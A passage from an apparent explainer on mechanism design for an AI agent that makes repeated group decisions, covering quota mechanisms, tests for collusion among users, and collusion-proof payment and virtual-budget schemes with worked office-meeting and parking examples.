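Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated how large the shortfall can be. In their version, each person may report a probability for each type, and the probabilities have to average out to the quota. If person i has mᵢ possible types and the quotas match the true frequencies, there is an equilibrium in which the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

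(1 / 2√K) × the sum over all people of (mᵢ − 1)^(3/2).

For example, a doctor who must prescribe three drugs in fixed proportions to 200 patients gives the wrong drug to at most 10% of them on average. For three colleagues with four types each, the bound is above 100% at 52 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to 25% at 1,000 rounds and to 10% at about 6,000.

Ball and Kattwinkel's bound covers the worst case, and many problems are easier. Jackson and Sonnenschein worked through one in which two people compete for an object that each values at either 1 or 10. The object is worth 5.50 on average to whoever gets it if the decision stands alone, 7.19 if two such decisions are linked and 7.69 if six are. The maximum is 7.75. The bound also assumes that people act alone. It shows that an equilibrium with few errors exists, but it doesn't show that a coalition would keep to it.

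### Why quotas do not stop a pair

If Anna shared the assistant with Ben alone, quotas would be enough to protect her. Ben has to report each type a quarter of the time and doesn't know which weeks matter to her, so whatever he does, she faces the same mix of reports in those weeks as in the others.

With three people, the quotas control what Ben and Carla each report but not how their reports combine. If all three are honest, each averages 1.125 points a week. A plain majority vote would give them the same average, since two weak preferences against one strong one only tie, so this example illustrates coalitions rather than the gains from quotas. Suppose Ben and Carla add up their true types every Sunday and file identical reports. If the sum is 2 or more in either direction, both report a strong preference for that option. If it is 1, both report a weak preference for that option. If it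 is zero, they toss a coin and both report a weak preference for whichever option comes up. Each of them then reports every type a quarter of the time, as the quotas require.

Ben and Carla's reports now add up to 2 or 4 in one direction every week, so Anna can never outvote them. At most, she can force a coin toss by reporting a strong preference against their two weak ones. Ben and Carla average about 1.172 each, and Anna averages 0.875.

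Ben and Carla can do even better by filing different reports. Each week, one reports a strong preference and the other a weak one for the same option, and they take turns. Their reports always add up to 3, which is more than Anna's strongest report, so they decide every meeting. They average 1.188 each, while Anna gets 0.75, the same as if she never reported, so the quotas don't protect her against this pair. Ben and Carla would get the same result by always voting together in a plain majority vote.

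People can collude within their quotas without telling each other their preferences. In an example from Jackson and Sonnenschein's extended version, at least seven people decide on many public projects, each of which costs 0.75. Each project is worth 1 to a person with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, and those who report that they value it share the cost. Everyone except the first person agrees on an order for the projects, then reports valuing the first two-thirds and none of the rest. These reports fit their quotas, and none of them gains by deviating alone. The first person has to pay the full cost of any project in the last third that he or she wants. As a result, only 8/9 of the projects go ahead, although almost all of them should.

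### Comparing reports jointly

Jackson and Sonnenschein's solution also checks combinations of reports. If Ben and Carla are honest and their preferences are unrelated, each of the 16 combinations of their reports should make up about a sixteenth of the weeks in which Anna reported a strong preference for the office. The AI agent finds the combination whose share differs most from a sixteenth. It does the same for Anna's other reports, and then for every other person and every group that leaves that person out. If a difference is larger than a set threshold, the group fails. The threshold falls to zero as K grows, but slowly enough that an honest person's chance of failing also goes to zero.

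When a group fails the test, the AI agent discards the group's reports and draws random ones that fit the quotas, but it doesn't fine anyone. It picks the smallest group that fails, since a larger group may fail only because it contains a smaller one that does. For example, if the office had a fourth colleague, Dan, and only Ben and Carla colluded, then Anna, Ben and Carla would look suspicious as a trio from Dan's position. Replacing all three colleagues' reports would punish Anna for what the other two did. The agent repeats the procedure until no group fails.

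Ben and Carla's penalty depends on whom the agent considers first. If it starts with Anna, the smallest failing group is Ben and Carla together, so the agent replaces both sets of reports. The decisions then have nothing to do with what Ben and Carla want, so each gets 0.75, while Anna is back to 1.125. If the agent starts with Ben, the smallest failing group is Carla alone, because her reports are far from random given his, and the agent replaces only hers. Ben's reports still reflect what the two of them wanted together, so each averages 0.984. In both cases, they would have done better by being honest.

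| Average points per week | Anna | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
| Ben and Carla file identical reports, no test | 0.875 | 1.172 | 1.172 | 3.219 |
| Ben and Carla take turns reporting "strong", no test | 0.750 | 1.188 | 1.188 | 3.125 |
| Identical reports, the AI agent replaces both | 1.125 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 2.625 |
| Identical reports, the AI agent replaces only Carla's | 1.125 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 3.094 |

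Ben and Carla could coordinate in a way that passes the test, but they would not gain jointly. If they pass, Anna faces the same mix of reports as she would from two honest colleagues, so she averages 1.125 by being honest. The rule already picks the option with the larger total value every week, so the three cannot average more than 3.375 together. This leaves at most 2.25 for Ben and Carla, which is what they get by being honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein's proof extends this reasoning to efficient rules that do not maximise a total.

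One of the two can still gain at the other's expense. Suppose Carla lets Ben write her reports. He arranges both lists so that every combination occurs exactly as often as it should, but he places the combinations that most favour the office in the weeks when he most wants the office, and those that most favour video in the weeks when he most wants video. The reports pass the test, and he gets 1.25. Carla drops to 0.75, and Anna still gets 1.125.

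The proof of the theorem's fifth property, which seems to rule out Ben's gain, assumes that the other members' reports are unrelated to what Ben truly wants. That is reasonable if the members only agree on a plan in advance, but not if they tell each other their preferences every Sunday. This gap matters little for Anna because Carla loses three times what Ben gains, so he could hardly compensate her, and taking turns would leave both worse off than reporting honestly. The exception is when "Carla" is really Ben's second account and has no preferences to give up.

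### How much a pair can hide

The guarantee holds for very large K. With fewer rounds, the AI agent has to tolerate some chance variation, and a pair that colludes carefully can stay within that tolerance.

Suppose Ben and Carla agree to file identical reports in a share q of the rounds and report independently in the rest. Two people who always report independently match in a quarter of rounds on average, so their number of matches over K rounds has a mean of K/4 and a standard deviation of √(3K/16), or about 0.43√K. The agreement adds an average of 0.75qK matches, which is about 1.73q√K standard deviations. If the AI agent acts when matches exceed the independent average by three standard deviations, the pair reaches that threshold on average when q is about 1.73/√K.

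| Rounds | Share of rounds matched by agreement | Number of such rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 24% | 12 |
| 200 | 12% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 55 |

The share falls as the record grows, but the number of rounds rises. A pair at exactly these levels would fail the test about half the time, so a cautious pair would stay below them. If Ben and Carla file identical reports every week, Anna loses 0.25 points a week. If her loss is proportional to q, she loses about 5% of her honest payoff over 52 rounds when they are at the threshold, and about 1% over 1,000. The true loss could be larger, because Ben and Carla would choose the weeks in which coordination helps them most.

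This calculation also assumes that the AI agent is checking for the right pattern. If Ben and Carla take turns reporting "strong", their reports never match, and an agent that checked only for too many matches would miss them. Jackson and Sonnenschein's test covers every combination of reports, but that leaves few observations of each. In a year of Mondays, Anna reports a strong preference for the office in 13 weeks, and the agent has to compare those weeks with 16 possible combinations of reports from Ben and Carla.

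Larger groups raise the risk of false alarms. An honest pair exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 cases. Ten residents form 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one honest pair fails is roughly 6%. A hundred residents form 4,950 pairs, of which six or seven would fail by chance. The AI agent can raise the threshold, but then real coalitions can manipulate their reports more without being detected.

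### Decisions that come one at a time

In the basic mechanism, everyone files all K reports before the AI agent decides anything, but an office assistant has to decide this Monday without knowing what people will report next month. Jackson and Sonnenschein also describe a version in which people use up their quotas as they go, and anyone who has no strong reports left has to report something else. Honest reporting still secures nearly the honest payoff if K is large and people are patient enough.

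A quota deters exaggeration only if people are patient enough to care about the weeks after their strong reports run out. If Ben values each week 2% less than the one before, even an endless series of weeks is worth only about 50 present ones to him, so the number of rounds that counts for the guarantee is closer to 50 than to 1,000. An employee who plans to leave soon has even less reason to save strong reports for later.

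The AI agent also has to test the record as it grows. In the extended version, Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest that the agent check all reports to date in every round. If a group fails, the agent makes random reports on its behalf until the cumulative record passes again. Their proposed threshold falls very slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the threshold is exactly one divided by the natural logarithm of that number, Ben and Carla can match by agreement in about 19% of 1,000 rounds without failing, compared with 5.5% in the table above.

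A pair that files identical reports every week is caught quickly, since an honest pair matches five times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. A patient pair is harder to catch in time. Ben and Carla could be honest for 945 rounds and then file identical reports in the next 55, and their excess matches would only just reach three standard deviations at the end. By then the AI agent has already made the decisions and can only change what happens next. This is tolerable for weekly meetings, but if the last few rounds settle whether to give up the office lease, using random reports afterwards does not undo that decision.

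The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all rounds are alike. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest grouping similar decisions and linking the decisions within each group. This works when there are many decisions of each kind, but not for a lease that comes up once in ten years, because there are no similar decisions to link it with.

People also have to take part in the whole series. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a seller who bargains over ten objects with a buyer. She must report that five are worth 0 to her and five are worth 8, and an object sells at the midpoint of the two reported values. Suppose the first five are truly worth 8 and the last five 0. If she can withdraw individual objects afterwards, she does best to report 0 for the first five and 8 for the last five, then withdraw the first five, claiming that she had to understate their value to meet the quota.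 She keeps the valuable objects and earns an average of 4.5 instead of 3 for each worthless one. An assistant that lets people opt out of individual decisions makes the same trick possible.

### When the quotas are wrong

The AI agent has to know how often each person should hold each type, and a new assistant can't know this. Errors in these frequencies do limited damage when people act alone. Ball and Kattwinkel calculated that if the quota for one of three drugs is one percentage point too low, a doctor with many patients prescribes the wrong drug to less than 2% of them.

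In general, when there are many rounds, each person increases the share of wrong decisions by at most the error in their quotas times one less than their number of types. If the quotas of all three colleagues are off by five percentage points, up to 3 × 3 × 5%, or 45%, of decisions could be wrong. That is a worst case, but the bound quickly becomes less useful as the number of people or types grows.

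Wrong quotas can also set off the joint test. Suppose Ben and Carla are honest and unconnected, and each cares strongly in 60% of weeks, but their quotas allow only 50%. If they report truthfully for as long as they can, both run out of strong reports about five-sixths of the way through and must report "weak" after that. Over the whole series, they report "strong" together in 30% of weeks instead of the expected 25%. After about 225 weeks, this difference amounts to three standard deviations. The AI agent would then replace the reports of two honest people because it had set their quotas too low.

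The agent sometimes needs less information. For voting problems in which people are as likely to favour one option as the other, Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest asking everyone to vote on each of the K decisions and rank them by importance. A tied vote goes to the person who ranked that decision higher. Nobody needs to know how often people feel strongly. However, everyone has to rank all the decisions at once, so the method doesn't suit decisions that come up weekly.

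### Honest people whose preferences move together

The most serious problem for a shared assistant is probably the assumption that people's preferences are independent. Colleagues share school holidays, train strikes and deadlines. If these give Ben and Carla the same type in a share q of weeks, and their types are otherwise unrelated, their honest reports follow the same formula as those of a colluding pair. Over 1,000 rounds, a q of 5.5%, or about three weeks a year, is enough to reach three standard deviations.

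In the extreme case, Ben and Carla live in the same village and always want the same thing, equally strongly. If everyone is honest and there is no test, they average 1.438 each and Anna gets 0.875. The rule should work this way, because two people want the same outcome and only one might object. If the AI agent applies the test and replaces both Ben's and Carla's reports, they fall to 0.75 each, Anna rises to 1.125, and the total drops from 3.75 to 2.625. If it replaces only Carla's reports, all three average 1.125. The harm is smaller because Ben's reports still express what both of them want.

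The AI agent could test the reports against the correlation it expects instead of testing them for independence. Jackson and Sonnenschein explain that honest reporting is then still nearly the best response to honest colleagues, but it no longer secures the honest payoff whatever the others do. Other equilibria can also appear, and for some problems no linking mechanism can remove them.

It's also unclear where the agent would learn what correlation to expect. If it learns from past reports, Ben and Carla can collude from the first week, and the agent will conclude that they have similar preferences. It could use outside evidence such as calendars, addresses or school holidays, but that evidence would explain only some correlations, and the agent would have to collect personal information to guard against a coalition that may not exist.

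### Preferences that last for weeks

Anna's, Ben's and Carla's preferences may also depend on their own preferences in earlier weeks. If Ben's childcare falls through, he may strongly prefer video for two months. Jackson and Sonnenschein found that such persistence can slow the gains from linking, but doesn't destroy the guaranteed payoff unless a person's preferences never change. Someone who wants the same thing equally strongly every week has nothing to trade between weeks.

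Types that persist from week to week also make the joint test less reliable. If everyone's type lasts four weeks and changes on the same Monday, two honest people with unrelated preferences match or differ for four weeks at a time, which doubles the standard deviation of their number of matches. An AI agent that treats the weeks as independent and sets its threshold at three standard deviations has actually set it at one and a half, so about one honest pair in 15 fails instead of one in 740.

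Economists have extended linking to preferences that persist, usually by assuming that a person's next type depends only on the current one and that the designer knows the probabilities. Ball and Kattwinkel describe Escobar and Toikka's 2013 mechanism, which uses statistical tests to reject histories of reports that honest people would be unlikely to produce. For instance, a test might reject Ben's reports because of how strong and weak ones alternate, even if the total number of strong ones is plausible.

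The target can be the payoffs from an efficient rule, or a mixture of those and the payoffs from always making the same decision. As people become more patient, their payoffs approach the target in every equilibrium. But the proof doesn't establish what people report, so it gives little information about which decisions the mechanism makes. This matters if the decisions also affect the employer.

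Renou and Tomala constructed a similar mechanism in 2015 for rules that are "undetectably efficient". With only one person, this means that any pattern of lies that changes the decisions but escapes detection, because it keeps the frequencies of reports right, makes that person worse off. Their result holds in every equilibrium, even when people can communicate through a mediator, but they also assume that people are very patient.

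Ball and Kattwinkel point out that all these mechanisms rely on precise knowledge of how preferences change. For the office assistant, this means knowing how long Ben's childcare problems usually last and how often Carla's start in the same week as his.

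## Mechanisms that guarantee each truthful person a payoff

Quotas guarantee an honest person nearly the payoff they would get if everyone were honest, but only over many rounds. If people can pay each other, an AI agent can guarantee exactly that payoff on average, over any number of rounds, so a coalition has nothing to gain. Researchers found this result by fixing an earlier mechanism that two people could exploit at a third person's expense.

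### The balanced team mechanism

VCG payments usually don't add up to zero, so someone outside the group has to cover the shortfall or take the surplus. The balanced team mechanism (Athey and Segal 2013), designed for repeated decisions, avoids this by moving money only between the principals. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka 2021) shows that it fails with three or more principals.

In each round, everyone reports their type, and the AI agent makes the decision that maximises the expected total payoff if the reports are true. For each principal i, it then calculates γᵢ, the amount by which i's new report changes the expected total payoff of everyone else over all remaining rounds. It takes the others' types from their reports in the previous round. Principal i receives γᵢ, which may be negative, and the other n − 1 principals share the cost equally. The net payment to i is

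yᵢ = γᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of γⱼ over all other principals j.

These payments add up to zero. They also make person i care about how each report affects the whole group, so honesty is i's best strategy if the others are honest.

Csóka's example has three principals, Blue, Red and Green. In the last round, the AI agent decides yes or no. A no gives everyone a payoff of 0. A yes gives Green a payoff of −6, and gives Blue and Red each 4 if their own type is high by then, or 1 if it is low. Yes is therefore the efficient decision only if both types are high. In every earlier round, Blue and Red each report how likely they are to end up with a high type.

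If both end up high, everyone except Blue gets 4 − 6 = −2 in total. Blue therefore has to pay when he raises his reported probability, and receives money when he lowers it:

γ for Blue = 2 × Red's previous report × (Blue's previous report − Blue's new report).

Blue can buy and sell his reported probability like a stock, at a price of twice Red's last report. If Blue and Red both alternate between reporting 0 and 1, they pay nothing when they go up, because the price is 0, and each receives 2 when they come down, because the price is then 2. Each also pays half of what the other receives, which leaves each with a profit of 1 every two rounds. Green pays the remaining 2. Over 52 rounds Green pays about 52, even though the decision can't be worth more than 2 to the three of them together.

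The decision also gets worse if Blue and Red lie in the last round as well. Suppose there are only two rounds, and Blue and Red each have an even chance of ending up high. If everyone is honest, Blue and Red expect 1 each and Green expects −1.5. If Blue and Red both report 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, the decision is always yes. They then expect 2.75 each, Green expects −6.5, and the expected total falls from 0.5 to −1.

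Blue and Red can collude without talking to each other. If Blue reports 0, Red loses nothing by raising his own report, so he does. Blue expects this and raises his too. Honesty is still an equilibrium in theory, but only because Blue is assumed to treat Red's latest report as the best forecast, even after Red's reports have swung between 0 and 1 for months. Csóka argues that if there is even a tiny chance that Blue expects something slightly different, Blue and Red alternate between high and low reports in every equilibrium.

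Athey and Segal also have an unbalanced version, in which each principal receives the others' reported payoffs from outside funds. A coalition's gains then come from whoever supplies those funds. In Csóka's example, two principals each value a yes at either 1,000 or −1 in every round, with equal probability. A principal whose value is −1 loses at most 2 by reporting 1,000, but raises the other's payoff by 999 or 1,001. If both always report 1,000, each averages 1,499.5 a round instead of 999.5. Yes is the wrong decision only when both values are −1, and the pair then loses just 2. Each can enforce the arrangement by reporting 1,000 only as long as the other does.

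### Settling each effect with the person it touches

In Csóka's repair, the AI agent processes the reports one at a time and calculates the effect of each using the new reports it has already processed. Anyone who gains or loses from a report then settles directly with the person who made it.

Suppose Blue's report raises Red's expected payoff by $15 and lowers Green's by $5. Blue receives $10 under either rule, so his incentive is the same. Under the old rule, Red and Green pay $5 each, so Green loses another $5. Under the new one, Red pays Blue $15 and Blue pays Green $5, which leaves Red and Green as well off as they were before the report.

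If everyone reports at the same moment, the AI agent can average the payments over all possible orders of the reports. Blue's price is then twice the average of Red's old and new reports. When Red and Blue both alternate between 0 and 1, they always buy and sell at a price of 1, so they make no profit.

Csóka and his co-authors later named this the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) works through a single decision by three people. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are deciding whether to go on a team trip. Each independently likes the idea with probability one half. The trip is worth 10 to anyone who likes the idea and −6 to anyone who doesn't, so the efficient rule is to go if at least two of them like it. If everyone is honest, the expected total value is 9, or 3 each.

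Suppose Anna and Ben dislike the trip, Carla likes it, and the AI agent processes their reports in that order.

1. After Anna's report, the trip happens only if both of the others like it, which has a probability of one quarter. Ben's and Carla's expected payoffs each fall from 3 to 2.5, so Anna pays them 0.5 each.
2. Ben's report rules out the trip. Anna's expected payoff rises from −1.5 to 0, so she pays Ben 1.5. Carla's falls from 2.5 to 0, so Ben pays her 2.5.
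3. Carla's report changes nothing, so nobody pays.

Anna ends up with −2.5, Ben with −0.5 and Carla with 3. If Anna had liked the trip, she would have ended up with 8.5. Whatever Ben and Carla report, she gets either −2.5 or 8.5, which average 3.

The general argument is similar. Anna's total at any point is her expected payoff, given all the reports so far, plus the payments she has already received. When somebody else's report changes her expected payoff, the payment cancels the change exactly. When Anna learns her own type and reports it, her total can go up or down, but these changes average zero if she is honest, because the earlier expectation already allowed for every type she might have. So her final payoff equals, on average, what she could expect at the start. This also holds over many rounds, as long as the calculation includes the effect of each report on future rounds.

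### Why a coalition has nothing to take

Write Cᵢ for the payoff that honesty secures for principal i. If honesty secures Cᵢ for every principal, whatever the others do, and these amounts add up to the highest total the group could possibly reach, Csóka and his co-authors call the result a guaranteed utility equilibrium. Now let some of the principals form a coalition while the rest stay honest. The outsiders still receive their guaranteed payoffs, so the coalition can expect at most

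highest possible total − the sum of Cⱼ over the outsiders = the sum of Cᵢ over the members.

The mechanism is collusion-proof in the sense that no coalition can raise its members' expected total payoff by misreporting while everyone else is honest. This holds regardless of the coalition's size, what its members tell each other or how they compensate each other.

To see what difference this makes in the trip example, suppose Ben and Carla agree that whenever exactly one of them likes the trip, both will claim to like it. The table compares the new rule with the single-decision version of the balanced team mechanism, in which the others share each payment equally. Its entries follow from payments that Csóka calculates.

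| Expected payoff | Anna | Ben and Carla together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest, either rule | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Ben and Carla lie, others share payments equally | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Ben and Carla lie, each effect settled directly | 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The lie wastes 0.5 in both cases, because the team sometimes goes on a trip that two of the three dislike. With equal sharing, Anna bears that loss and pays the pair another 1.5, whereas with direct settlement the pair bears the whole loss.

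A mechanism can guarantee each truthful person a payoff and still be open to collusion. Csóka also constructs a VCG rule that guarantees each honest person 3 in this example, but its payments don't add up to zero. If all three people share their types, they can report in a way that leaves every decision unchanged but makes the AI agent pay each of them 1 or 3 every time. Their expected total then rises from 9 to 15. The rule fails the second half of the definition because outside money raises the highest possible total above the sum of the guarantees.

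Csóka, Liu and colleagues, in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, proved the general result for repeated decisions, that every Nash equilibrium gives each principal the same payoff as honesty does. This holds even if people take hidden actions or can observe what the others truly wanted in earlier rounds. The second case matters for colleagues who share an assistant, because they usually find out eventually what the others wanted.

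### Which rules can survive collusion

The discussion so far assumes that the AI agent tries to maximize its principals' total payoff. Liu (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, asked which other decision rules can survive collusion. In his model, a mediator collects everybody's true types, decides what they will report to the mechanism, and arranges payments among them that add up to zero. Liu calls a mechanism collusion-proof if every such scheme that the members would accept gives each of them the same expected payoff as honesty.

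The answer depends on a property he calls incentive efficiency. A decision rule has this property if the principals cannot raise their expected total payoff by replacing their true types with other reports. The rule that always picks the best option for the group has it. A rule that ignores the reports also has it, because changing the reports does not change the decision.

Liu proved that, for any incentive-efficient rule, payments among the people can make honesty an equilibrium and the mechanism collusion-proof. The payments work much like Csóka's, in that people report in a fixed order and pairs settle directly with each other. If people's current preferences are weak predictors of their preferences in the distant future, and everyone expects beforehand to gain from the rule, then sufficiently patient people also want to keep taking part.

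Conversely, if a rule is not incentive efficient, no payments that add up to zero and make honesty an equilibrium can make it collusion-proof when preferences again fade over time and people are patient enough. Liu proves this by constructing an equilibrium in which people coordinate their reports and reach the efficient outcome for themselves. For two people, the balanced team mechanism is collusion-proof.

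### What this means for fairness and for outsiders

Liu's result is about economic mechanisms in general, but it limits what an AI agent can do against the wishes of all its principals. Suppose the employer loses 4 from each office meeting, on the scale where a strong preference counts as 2 and a weak one as 1. To account for this loss, the AI agent chooses the office only if the reports favour it by more than 4. One week all three colleagues weakly prefer the office, a total of 3, so they meet by video if they report honestly. But if they all report a strong preference, the total is 6 and they meet in the office. Each of them gains 1 and the employer loses 4. By Liu's result, no payments among the three can reliably prevent this if they are patient.

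The AI agent can still protect the employer by limiting how much the decision depends on the reports. It could allow office meetings only in the first week of each month, whatever anyone reports, and do what the team wants in that week. This rule is incentive efficient, because the team cannot improve on it by misreporting. It is also cruder, since the team cannot meet at the office in other weeks even when all three members strongly want to. The AI agent could instead make the team pay the employer 4 for every office meeting, so that the team bears the cost. It could also treat the employer as a fourth principal, who would then have a guaranteed payoff like everyone else, provided that he can also pay and receive money.

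Fairness among the principals raises a similar problem. Suppose the AI agent counts Anna's preference twice because she has the longest commute. One week she strongly prefers the office, Ben weakly prefers video and Carla strongly prefers video. With the double weight, Anna wins by 4 to 3. But Ben and Carla together gain 3 from a video meeting and Anna loses only 2, so they can pay her 2.5 to report a weak preference, which leaves all three better off. Anna can therefore sell her extra weight. This is harmless if the weight was meant to make her better off, but not if it was meant to let her get her way more often.

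Fairness in money is easier to achieve, because the AI agent can add fixed payments that don't depend on anything people report later, and the guarantees still add up to the same total. In Csóka's example, one person always prefers yes by 100 and the other always prefers no by 101, so the efficient decision is no in every round. He suggests that a practical mechanism would probably make the winner pay the loser some compensation, and such a payment gives neither of them a reason to lie.

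### Replacing money with virtual budgets

Most shared assistants can't transfer money between their users. They also start without information about how often each person will care strongly, whereas the mechanism above takes everyone's initial type as given. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025, revised 2026) addresses both problems.

In his example, three principals compete for one item in every round, such as a parking space that the AI agent assigns each day. Its value to the first principal is spread evenly between 2 and 14, and its value to the second between 5 and 11. It is always worth 8 to the third. At the start, each principal reports how their values vary, and then they report a value every day.

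Each honest principal receives a minimum payoff, which Csóka calls the fair floor. It is what the principal would get on average if all three had the same spread of values and the space always went to whoever valued it most that day. For n people with values spread evenly between a and b, the floor is

(a + nb) / (n(n + 1)).

This gives floors of 3.67 a day for the first principal, 3.17 for the second and 2.67 for the third. All three value the space at 8 on average, but the first gains most from getting it on the right days. The floors add up to 9.5 and an efficient assignment is worth about 9.94, so the AI agent can cover all of them. Csóka proves that this is possible for any combination of spreads. So if Ben lies about his spread at the start, he changes how the AI agent divides what is left over, but he can't push an honest Anna below her floor.

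When the principals can't use money, the AI agent records the payments instead of making them. It multiplies the first principal's reported value by 0.84 and the second's by 0.96, leaves the third's unchanged, and gives the space to whoever has the highest result. For every pair of principals, it keeps a running total of how much one person's reports have helped or harmed the other, compared with what it expected from the spread reported at the start. Each pair has a virtual budget, and someone who has harmed the other by more than that budget loses all access to the space from then on.

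An honest person's entries average zero, so over T rounds the running total strays from zero only by chance, by an amount that grows like √T. The budgets grow like √T ln T, which is faster, and an honest person is unlikely to exceed one. Somebody who steadily misreports at another's expense builds up a total that grows in proportion to T, and eventually exceeds any such budget. But since nobody ever pays the recorded amounts, the others can harm Anna up to the limit of their budgets and never make up for it. Most of the loss in the guarantee comes from this. For the first principal, the guarantee over T rounds is

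3.67T − 10.26√T ln T − 13.25.

| Rounds | Guaranteed payoff per round | Share of the fair floor |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | None | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 3.29 | 90% |

Taking turns would give each principal the space every third day, which is worth 2.67 on average, and nobody could manipulate it. The first principal's guarantee doesn't exceed this until about 8,700 rounds, or nearly 24 years of daily decisions, and the third principal's never does. These are worst cases, and principals might do much better in practice, but with only a few hundred decisions the theorem is no reason to prefer the mechanism to taking turns. Csóka believes that better techniques could reduce the loss to the order of ln T, which would make the guarantee useful after far fewer rounds.

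He doesn't expect everyone to report honestly. As under quotas, each person can fall back on the guarantee by reporting truthfully, so in any equilibrium the group's total payoff is at least the sum of the guarantees.

### Artificial currencies

Another way to avoid using money is to give everyone tokens that are worthless outside the mechanism and let them bid with them. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer studied such schemes, and Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos later studied the same kind of repeated allocation. The question is again what one person can secure if everyone else colludes against her.

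Colluders can block a truthful person only by spending their own tokens, which limits the harm they can do. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each have 100 tokens for 300 days, the highest bidder gets the space and pays the bid, and Anna really needs it on 100 unpredictable days. She bids 5/3 of a token on each of those days. Ben and Carla have 200 tokens between them, so they can outbid her on at most 120 of the 300 days. They don't know which days she needs the space, so on average they block at most 40% of those days. Even if they block her as much as they can, Anna gets the space on about 60 of her 100 days, which uses up her tokens.

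The fair floor would be higher here. If each of the three needed the space on a random third of days, at least one of them would need it on 19 days out of 27, or about 211 of the 300, so each would get it on about 70 of the days they needed it. With a very large number of people, the simple bidding strategy secures half of the days on which a person needs the space, and the fair floor is 1 − 1/e of those days, or about 63%.

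That last figure is also a general bound. Csóka uses Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos's result that someone who gets the item no more often than their fair share can receive at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the fair floor. Under any rule, at least one person gets the item no more often than their fair share, so no rule can give everybody more than 1.58 times their floor. The floors are therefore at least 63% of the best that any rule could guarantee to everyone.

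Csóka tightened this considerably by proving that no rule can give everyone more than 1.283 times their floor, so the floors reach at least 1/1.283, or 77.9%, of what is possible. If each person must also receive the item a fixed share of the time, as in the mechanism of Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, the limit falls to 1.147 times the floor and the percentage rises to 87.2%. It rises only because the floors are compared with fewer rules. Both percentages are for the floors before subtracting the loss from not using money.

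### Where the guarantees stop

Anna's payoff is guaranteed only if Ben and Carla don't know her current type when they report. Suppose all three report on the trip at the same time, and the AI agent averages the payments over all orders. If Ben and Carla already know what Anna wants, they can raise their joint payoff from 6 to 6.5 at her expense without changing any decision. For example, when all three like the trip, either Ben or Carla pretends not to, and the resulting payments give the pair an extra 1.

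Csóka's condition is weaker than complete secrecy. Anna only has to be able to report a change in her preferences before anyone else learns of it. If the AI agent processes her report first, she gets −2.5 or 8.5 whatever the others know. An assistant could therefore let people report as soon as they know what they want, before they discuss it with each other.

This doesn't help when one event changes several people's preferences at once, because they can't all be first. The AI agent can account for a verifiable train strike, since the model allows for public events. It has more trouble with a shared deadline that it doesn't know about. According to the later Csóka paper, the exact version of the mechanism does not tolerate even small departures from independence.

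The version with payments also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone and that nobody minds risk. Whether Anna gets −2.5 or 8.5 depends on her own preferences, and she might reasonably refuse that gamble. The idea came from business contracts, where such risks are normal. In *Efficient Teamwork*, first circulated in 2006, Csóka designed a way to choose contractors for a joint project and coordinate their work. There, too, resisting collusion involves a trade-off, because the version that does so is only approximately efficient.

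The guarantees apply to accounts, and one person may hold several. Suppose the values of Anna, Ben and Carla are all spread evenly between 2 and 14, so that each has a floor of 3.67. Ben then opens a second account, and the AI agent gives all four accounts equal weight. Every guarantee still formally holds, but Anna's and Carla's floors fall to 2.9, while Ben can secure 5 by splitting his demand between his two accounts.

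In first-price tendering, where bidders compete for a contract and the winner gets the price it asked for, Csóka found that bidding under several identities brings no advantage over bidding as one openly declared consortium. That argument covers the choice among bids, but not an AI agent that promises every account a share. Such an agent has to attach the weights to people rather than accounts, so it needs some way to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person.

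## What keeps a coalition together

Someone who controls two accounts can make them cooperate. Ben and Carla are two people with different preferences, so their coalition has its own incentive problem. Each needs a reason to tell the other the truth on Sunday and to submit the agreed report on Monday.

Suppose the AI agent holds a plain majority vote between office and video. As before, each person is equally likely to prefer either option, and equally likely to care weakly (getting their way is worth 1 point) or strongly (2 points). Ben and Carla agree that when they disagree and one of them cares more, both will vote for that person's option. In all other weeks they vote honestly. If both keep the agreement, each averages about 1.19 points a week instead of 1.125.

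Ben can cheat Carla in two ways. In a week when they disagree and he cares only weakly, he can tell her he cares strongly, which gains him half a point on average. Or he can promise to vote for her option and then vote for his own. That also gains him half a point on average, because Anna sides with him half the time. If both always claim to care strongly, the pact never applies and they return to honest voting.

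Economists have studied honesty inside a coalition mostly for single decisions, and loyalty mostly for repeated ones.

### Honesty inside the coalition

Early work didn't address whether colluders would be honest with each other. In his overview of the field, *Collusion et information asymétrique* (1997), Laffont recounts that he and Green, among others, assumed that colluders could freely discover each other's private information. He objects that this approach never explained why the designer couldn't discover it in the same way.

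If colluders have to rely on each other's word, they may miss profitable lies. Suppose that if Ben and Carla misreport together, Ben gains either 2 or 6 and Carla loses either 1 or 5. Each person's two values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own. Misreporting benefits the pair overall unless Ben gains 2 and Carla loses 5. If they misreported in the other three cases and told the truth in that one, they would gain an average of 1.75 between them across all four.

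No side contract can achieve this. When Ben gains 6, he can pay less by pretending that he gains only 2. The deal would still go ahead half the time, at a price acceptable to someone who gains 4 less than he does. To keep him honest, the side contract has to leave him at least 2 whenever he gains 6. For the same reason, it has to leave Carla at least 2 whenever she loses only 1. Each of these cases happens half the time, so keeping both of them honest requires 2 on average, which is more than the 1.75 available. Economists call such amounts information rents. Ben and Carla could instead agree that he pays her 5 whenever he wants the misreport. This simpler deal brings in 1.5 on average, because it misses the case in which he gains 2 and she loses 1.

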